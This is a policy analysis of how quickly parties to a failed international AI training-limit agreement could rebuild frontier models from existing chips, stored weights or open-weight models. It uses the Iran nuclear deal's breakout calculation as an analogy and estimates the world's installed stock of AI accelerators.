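# Estimating how quickly frontier AI could be rebuilt from the world's existing chips

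## Training limits and the chips they leave in place

Under one kind of proposed international agreement on AI, governments would limit the training of the most capable models, known as frontier models, but leave the world's AI chips running for ordinary commercial use. If the agreement failed, its former parties could turn those chips back to training. Reconstitution time is how long a party would take, after deciding to resume training, to regain a model at a stated capability level using chips it already has. It affects how far each party can rely on the agreement while it lasts.

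Interest in such agreements grew in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. By September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that such an agreement between two rivals lasts only as long as each country could still respond in time if the other secretly moved ahead.

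### Basic terms

Current AI models consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle a great many times. Inference uses the trained model to answer requests and does not change the weights. A developer can store and copy the weights, so a model remains available long after the chips used to train it are put to other uses.

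Training and inference both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second. Chips built for this work are called accelerators and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a short number format that gives up precision for speed. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two H100-equivalents. No training run reaches peak speed, because chips have to wait for data and for each other. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation.

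Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of 16 H100s, which at 50 percent utilisation perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5). At that speed, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and one of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. Extending the example to larger clusters at the same utilisation gives about a week for the larger run on 1,600 H100s and less than a day on 16,000.

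### Why limit training and leave inference running

Scher and colleagues would prefer an agreement that limits what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An agreement can limit training computation instead, because inspectors can estimate it in advance and frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are difficult to hide.

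Inference on existing models has economic value today and does not by itself produce a more capable model. An agreement that switched off the chips would take away services that people and companies already use, and governments would find it much harder to sign. Leaving inference alone is reasonable only if no existing model is too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues would extend controls to inference once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI research, and they expect those controls to be more invasive.

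The difficulty with training limits is that an accelerator can both train models and serve requests. A company that serves requests under an agreement keeps its chips, power supply and cooling, and probably its staff and the weights of its earlier models. It could not move every chip to training at once, but it would not be starting from an empty site. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a notice period of four months for withdrawal, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A party that already has its data centres can skip construction.

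### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published the most detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can develop it safely, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and a technical body would run inspections. Scher and colleagues present the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

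The central rule bars any party from conducting or permitting a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and they need a report beforehand, with code and data, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. The article requires this approval, but the commentary printed beside it describes these runs as needing only a report. Smaller runs need neither a report nor approval. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 ceiling and released the weights of many of them, so an agreement could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications. The technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

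The ceiling was low even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues add two more models just above the ceiling: DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They set the ceiling low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that after two years. The draft also prohibits research that would make training more efficient, because otherwise the same ceiling would permit more capable models every year.

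To enforce the ceiling, the parties would have to know where the chips are, so any set of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed this limit by accident. The draft defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while the definition given earlier uses 8-bit speed. An H100 counts as one under either definition, but the count can differ for chips that gain more or less speed than an H100 does from using 8-bit numbers.

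Each party would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register of every chip in them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty with sites below 100. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared workloads to check that the operator had described them correctly. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training generally needs faster connections than inference does. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the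 operator would have to power them off.

These measures mainly address secret violations. The 16-chip threshold makes a hidden training run slow, but it does little to delay a party that leaves openly and uses the large clusters it has declared. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips make breakout time too short, so that a country flouting the agreement could move before others stopped it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still keep the chips, relying on verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. Gathering chips into known places would help with enforcement, since other states can more easily watch such sites and, in a crisis, attack them. The draft also allows limits on the annual production of new chips, so that parties do not accumulate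 the means for a faster breakout. It gives no estimate of how long a breakout with the existing chips would take.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

The term breakout comes from nuclear policy, where it commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It was a main yardstick for the 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Negotiators could calculate this time and change it by bargaining over its inputs.

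The calculation concerns uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for power reactors usually less than 5 percent, and weapons material about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and breakout time follows by division:

Breakout time in months = enrichment work needed ÷ enrichment capacity per month

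*Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates how long Iran would have needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and gives all the inputs. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks Iran's nuclear programme, assumed a bomb with 16 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 4,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges had averaged 0.79 SWU a year each. In October 2015 about 9,000 of them were operating at the Natanz plant, which gives 7,110 SWU a year, or 592 a month. Dividing 4,000 by 592 gives 6.8 months. The agreement allowed 5,060 operating machines, with a capacity of about 333 SWU a month, which raises the estimate to 12 months.

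Iran also had a stockpile of low-enriched uranium, and starting from that material leaves only about 955 SWU of enrichment work.

| Centrifuges operating | Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | Capacity per month (SWU) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (before the deal) | Natural uranium | 4,000 | 592 | 6.8 months |
| 9,000 (before the deal) | Low-enriched uranium | 955 | 592 | 1.6 months |
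| 5,060 (deal limit) | Natural uranium | 4,000 | 333 | 12 months |
| 5,060 (deal limit) | Low-enriched uranium | 955 | 333 | 2.9 months |

The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", as quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry’s Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The figures in the table support that description. The cut in centrifuges alone would have lengthened breakout time from 1.6 to 2.9 months, while removing the stockpile alone would have lengthened it to 6.8 months. The negotiators needed both measures to reach a year. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb requires about 1,053 kilograms of the low-enriched gas, and the deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms. Model weights are similar in some ways, because they store the results of computation that a developer has already done.

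Official figures follow the same pattern. Under the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, from April 2015, installed centrifuges would fall from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium, and the uranium stockpile would fall from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The document put breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it, for at least ten years. The 19,000 centrifuges include idle machines. About 10,200 were enriching in July 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*.

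Other assumptions can produce a similar answer. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), assumed that one bomb requires 5,000 SWU and that each centrifuge produces 1 SWU a year. With 9,000 centrifuges and natural uranium, he estimated six to seven months. Both of his inputs are about a quarter higher than the Wisconsin Project's, so the differences cancel here, but they may not in other estimates. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists several judgements that affect the result, including how quickly Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges, how many would break in the process and how much material it would waste.

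The Iran nuclear deal required Iran to remove its surplus centrifuges and the associated pipework and store them under continuous IAEA monitoring (European External Action Service, *Annex I*). This reduced Iran's enrichment capacity, so enriching a given amount of uranium would take longer. An AI agreement that caps training runs but leaves every chip in service would not reduce computing capacity in this way.

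### What the calculation left out

The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that, besides producing enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have had to convert the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. These steps would have taken several months or longer, and more centrifuges would not have shortened them. Whether they add to the total time depends on whether they can be done during enrichment. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies estimated that the steps other than producing the uranium would take about one year, and assumed that Iran could carry them out at the same time as enrichment. The total was therefore still about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

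The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret facilities, a route known as "sneak-out". The estimate measured only capacity, not whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb or would accept the consequences of building a single untested one.

Only part of the breakout time is available for a response, because Heinonen's estimate includes both the time to detect a violation and the time to act on it. He expected the IAEA to notice an open violation within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two before taking formal action. If Iran concealed the work, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and clarifications at least another month, so a quarter of a one-year breakout period could pass before anyone confirmed the violation.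 Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, later wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time for an international response.

The later history of the Iran nuclear deal shows that restoring the same limits may not restore the same breakout time, because limits on equipment cannot remove knowledge gained in the meantime. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. By March 2022 the US government estimated breakout time at as little as one week. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials said that if Iran returned to the limits, breakout time would lengthen again but stay below a year, because Iran had learned from operating more advanced centrifuges.

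### A proposal to define an AI pause by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of the US–Chinese summit, applies the approach of the Iran deal to AI. Its author argues that a pause should hold AI at a level from which a skilled, well-resourced team would still need a set minimum time to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, rather than being defined only by a capability level, a maximum number of chips or a maximum training run. The dangerous capabilities the author names are fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, and the ability to carry out biological attacks on people. The target for this breakout time is two to three years "at bare minimum".

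The main reason for such a long period is that a capable model can help researchers build a better one, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium does not make the next kilogram easier to enrich. The author therefore expects the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities to go faster than the fifth before it. A pause at 80 percent of the way might be safe in itself but still leave too little time to detect a violator.

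The second reason is uncertainty about the true breakout time. The author wants to be confident that it is at least one year, so that slow institutions can react, and notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. It would be tolerable to estimate three years and find that the true time was one, but not to estimate one year and find that it was four months. The author concedes that the one-year floor is somewhat arbitrary.

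The pause would limit both chips and models. A pause that permits a stronger model might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. The overseeing authority could tighten either limit later, for example if someone leaked a more efficient training method. The author's gut instinct is also to destroy the weights of some existing models, including at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author estimates that fully autonomous self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so the target breakout time of two to three years would require fewer chips, weaker starting models or both.

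The proposal gives no calculation for these figures like the one for Iran. It does not include how many chips are installed, how much computation the dangerous model would need, or a schedule for the work in between. The trade of one model against a doubling of chips is an illustration, and the two to three years are based on the author's judgement of how quickly institutions respond and how wrong the estimate might be.

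## What counts as rebuilding: the starting point and the target

The Iran calculation had a fixed target of enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and its result depended heavily on the starting material. An AI developer starts from whatever models, code, data and experience it still has when the agreement fails.

### The definition

Reconstitution time is T(S, G), where S is what a party still has on the day it decides to resume training and G is the capability level it has to reach. T is defined only when both are specified. A party with its old weights on disk could return to its old level in about an hour, while one with the same chips but no weights, records or experienced engineers might need years.

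Reconstitution time starts when a party decides to rebuild, which may be well before any announcement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that if an agreement has a fixed end date and developers are confident that nobody will renew it, they could use the remaining time to prepare. Part of the reconstitution time would then pass while the agreement was still in force. Reconstitution time ends when the party has a trained model that reaches the target level in tests, even if it never releases the model.

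The date of the decision also matters because it determines which chips the party already has. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing capacity keeps growing during a pause that both sides obey. A secret effort begun in the fifth year would therefore take less time to reach the frontier than one begun in the first, even though no permitted model had improved.

Specifying a capability level requires a scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, so good results on hard tests count for more. Epoch set the index's arbitrary units by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14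 points a year since September 2024. A specialised model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field, so an agreement concerned with hacking or biological weapons would need separate tests.

### Four starting points and three targets

A party might keep its frontier weights, either in service or in storage. It might instead destroy them but keep its code, training data and staff, so it would know how to make the model but have to repeat the computation. In a third case, only open-weight models are left, which anyone can download because their developers have published the weights. Engineers could study and extend these models, but would lack the private code and data behind the best closed ones. In a fourth, the teams may have dispersed and their records may be lost. Copies of open-weight models would still exist, but the party would have to assemble and train people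 before it could improve on them. Real agreements could fall between these cases, for example by destroying weights and code but leaving the staff in place.

The target could be the most capable level the agreement allowed before it failed (the last permitted frontier), the frontier at the moment of the agreement, or a level that nobody has reached before. The first two are the same if an agreement freezes development on the day it starts, but many proposals would not do that. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses, the United States and China agree in 2029 but pause development only in 2035, at the level of top human experts. The last permitted frontier would then be six years ahead of the frontier at the moment of the agreement. Under a low ceiling such as 10^24 FLOP, the last permitted frontier would instead be behind, because new models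 would be weaker than the best models that existed before the agreement.

| What the party still has | To return to a level reached before | To reach a new level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights | Load the stored model | Do new research, then train |
| Code, data and staff, without the weights | Repeat a known training run | Do new research without the old models' help, then train |
| Open-weight models only | Work out the missing methods, replace the data, then train | Recover the missing methods, do new research, then train |
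| Open-weight models, without experienced teams or records | Recruit and train staff, recover the methods, then train | Rebuild the teams and methods, do new research, then train |

Strictly speaking, reconstitution means regaining a level the party once had. Breakout time is the time it takes to reach a new, forbidden level, and the September 2026 proposal set a target of two to three years for it. A party that has destroyed its weights would probably regain the old frontier on the way to the new level, so reconstitution may be one part of its breakout.

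### Stored weights, further training and copying

If a model's weights are kept in storage, the reconstitution time for that model's level is close to zero. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 37 minutes. Sealing the weights would let inspectors notice a breach but would add little delay, because a developer only has to copy a file, whereas Iran would have had to reinstall its stored centrifuges before using them.

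Further training of an open-weight model counts as a rebuild if the result reaches the target, because the definition depends only on the level reached. This can be fast. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", the company wrote, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the training that follows the first long phase on text, and GLM-5.3 kept the same base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have started the work before it released GLM-5.2, so the 59 days are only a rough guide to how long it took.

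How far GLM-5.3 advanced depends on the test. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws, and beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where models must develop working attacks, it trailed both, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A party could cite CyberGym alone to claim it had rebuilt the frontier, so the target should be based on a broad set of tests.

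Breadth matters even more for a model that copies a stronger one. In distillation, a developer has a strong model generate many outputs and trains a weaker model on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds weak evidence that this can reduce the computation needed by several times, but describes a tenfold reduction across a broad range of abilities as doubtful. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, some skills carried over better than others. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent in mathematics but only 49.1 percent in science.

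Kimi K3 may be a larger example of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* accepts that distillation played a part but argues that it was nowhere near the whole explanation. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But British and US government testers found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A distilled model should count as a rebuild when it reaches the target on tests its developer did not choose, and Kimi K3 would not have passed in cybersecurity.

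### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If every developer destroyed its closed frontier models, the best open-weight model would be the best model left. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models therefore limits how far back destruction could push the starting point.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its October 2025 study. The test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six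 months.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of frontier progress, with an interval of six to nine and a half months.

Several other groups have measured the lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own sets of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result for hacking. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and records how long it took an open model to pass each score after a closed model first did. It separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily obtain.

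| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI, two open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
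| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately. Epoch warns that open-weight developers seem to tune their models to public tests more aggressively, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. Both would make the real gap larger than Epoch's estimate of four months. But private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores, which would make the gap look larger than it is. A range of four to ten months covers all these results, with six to eight as a reasonable middle.

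These months measure the age of the open-weight level, not the time anyone would need to get from it back to the frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model at the time. Kimi K3 matched the American frontier of about five months earlier, but on current trends its developer, Moonshot, would not reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until 8.6 months after that model's release. The trend for Chinese developers as a whole gave 11 months. The 8.6-month and 11-month figures describe companies that have fewer chips and are still working out the methods, so a party that had already built a frontier model and kept its records could be quicker.

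### Whether destroying weights buys time

The case for destroying weights depends on four claims: that the parties can eliminate every copy, that the surviving models are clearly weaker, that no shortcut closes the gap easily, and that retraining is slow even for people who have done it before. If all four hold, a party that abandons the agreement needs substantial time to regain the frontier.

It would be hard to verify that every copy of a model had been eliminated. A 2.8-terabyte file fits on a single hard drive, which is harder for inspectors to find than a large data centre. Developers guard their closed models, so there may be few copies, but one hidden copy would cut its owner's reconstitution time to almost nothing while the parties that complied still had to retrain.

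The surviving models are weaker today, but not at every task that matters for a rebuild. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which researchers use to speed up their experiments. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial growth. The gap could also shrink before destruction began, because any developer that published its weights during the negotiations would permanently raise the capability of the surviving models. An agreement would have to stop such releases early.

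Outputs saved from a model remain after the model is destroyed, and developers can use them to train a new one. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At roughly four bytes per token, 4 billion tokens take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Saved outputs would shorten the work of rebuilding a model, though strong reasoning across many tasks usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error. An agreement to destroy weights should therefore cover saved outputs too.

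Retraining is slow mainly when developers do not know what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, and a group that still had its old code and records could skip many of those experiments. Even with limited public information, a small outside academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A known method still requires a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes three months in an illustrative example. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls as methods improve.

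Destroying the weights would also end the best of the AI services that training limits are meant to preserve. In return, governments would get a delay that depends mostly on how long a training run and the work around it take, because developers would still know how to build the models.

### The standard case

The following sections assume that a party has destroyed its frontier weights but kept its data, code and staff, and that its target is the frontier of late 2026. There would be almost nothing to calculate if it had kept the weights. If its teams had dispersed, the time to rebuild would depend mainly on how quickly people could relearn the work, which we cannot predict by counting chips.

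The frontier here means the strongest models that developers had released by late 2026, since outsiders cannot test unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch's index in June 2026, and another six months at 14 points a year would bring the frontier to about 167. This extrapolation would be too low if progress were faster in the second half of the year. The standard case assumes that the party trains a new model from scratch. Starting from an open-weight model could shorten the time.

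## How many AI chips the world has installed

In the standard case, a party has to repeat the training computation for the model it destroyed, so its reconstitution time depends partly on how many chips it has. Nobody publishes a full register of AI chips, and most companies keep their sales figures private. Researchers therefore estimate the number, mostly from financial reports. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which covers the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon.

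### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI works out how much of the revenue came from each type of chip, mainly from what Nvidia tells investors, and divides by an average price taken from press and analyst reports:

Chips sold = revenue from AI chips × share from this type ÷ average price

Epoch AI then converts the result into H100-equivalents (H100e), using peak 8-bit speed.

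For example, dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of how many H20s Nvidia sold. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. From February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's AI computing revenue was $102.3 billion, and about 13 percent of it, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. At roughly $12,200 each, that is 1.09 million chips, close to the figure of about 1 million for 2024 from analysts quoted by Reuters.

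H20s can be converted to H100 equivalents (H100e) using total processing performance (TPP), the rating in US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the H100's at about 15,800. Each H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100e, so 1.09 million H20s equal about 160,000 H100e.

Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google mostly uses them itself. It buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Broadcom said that custom accelerators made up about 65 percent of its AI chip revenue in one quarter, which suggests about $13 billion for the year if that share held. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates the price of each chip by adding up the cost of the parts and assuming that Broadcom keeps about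 60 percent of the selling price as gross profit. This gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7, the newest chip in the estimate. One research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips.

For the other companies, Epoch AI uses whatever evidence is available. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. Cambricon's annual report gives unit sales. Epoch AI subtracts the small chips for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators in 2025.

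Huawei publishes no such figure, and outside estimates disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, and suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

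The conversion matters because the chips differ greatly in speed. The figures below come from Epoch AI, except the H20 figure, which is the ratio calculated above. The Ascend 910B figure is Epoch AI's H100e total for the chip divided by its estimate of the number sold.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | About 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | About 2.3 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
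| Ascend 910C | Huawei | About 0.76 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | About 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | About 0.35 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | About 0.26 |
| H20 | Nvidia | About 0.15 |

One million B300s have the same peak speed as almost 17 million H20s. However, chips with the same rated peak speed can perform differently in practice.

### How accurate the count is

Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the estimate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300), not counting sales to China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If each Hopper counts as 1 H100e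 and each Blackwell as 2.5, Huang's figures come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to 10.65 million, about 7 percent less.

The estimate for Amazon was much further off at first. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, partly by studying two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. Amazon's disclosure a month later showed that this was about 1.8 times the actual number. The two sites probably held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025, which gave a sound minimum, but Epoch AI largely had to guess what share of Amazon's chips was elsewhere. Because Trainium2 is fairly slow, the error came to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 5 percent of the world total at the time.

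Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals for most of its figures, typically ranging from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. The same interval around a world total of 20 million H100e would be 13 to 30 million. The uncertainty in the total is probably smaller, because errors for different companies partly cancel out and Nvidia's own figures support the largest part of the estimate.

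The database leaves out chips from several makers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, though most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova are also missing. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. The database also leaves out gaming chips, which are poorly suited to large AI workloads.

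Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which inflates its estimate. Accelerators probably last between three and six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be out of use. The effect is small because the stock has grown so quickly. Dean estimated that the world had 4 million H100e at the end of 2023. Even if their owners scrapped all of them by the end of 2026, the total would fall by less than a tenth. Counting retired chips may therefore roughly offset the omission of some makers.

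### Totals and growth

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave Epoch AI's first world total, which was more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI published the data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the power a data centre needs.

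The later total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. The companies sold more than 10 million of these in 2025. Much of the increase over the January figure is probably because the Nvidia revenue data available in January ended in October.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added by chip sales each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds that some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

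Google's chips have helped fill the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. The computing power shipped was double the previous quarter's, while the number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, because the newer TPUs are faster.

These growth rates suggest a rough total of 45 to 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. If the total also grows 2.5 times in a year, it rises from 20 million to 50 million. If only annual sales grow 2.5 times, and exactly 10 million H100e were sold in 2025, sales in 2026 add 25 million, for a total of 45 million. Epoch AI's chip data somewhat support the higher figure, since they show that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Both totals are extrapolations, and anyone repeating the calculation should replace them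 with the latest figure in Epoch AI's sales database, which was updated on 24 November 2026.

### Sold chips and working chips

Epoch AI tries to count the chips that makers have delivered, whether or not the chips are running. A delivered chip cannot train anything until its owner installs it in a data centre with enough power and cooling. To estimate the installed stock, we have to subtract the most recent deliveries from Epoch's count.

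The length of the delay is uncertain, but one to two quarters seems reasonable for the world as a whole. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, assume four months between sale and deployment for Huawei's chips. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the stock increases by about 26 percent each quarter, so a one-quarter delay means dividing the total by 1.26, and a two-quarter delay means dividing it by 1.58.

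| Date | Sold (million H100e) | Working, one-quarter delay | Working, two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 16 | 12 to 13 |
| End of 2026 (extrapolated) | 45 to 50 | 36 to 40 | 28 to 32 |

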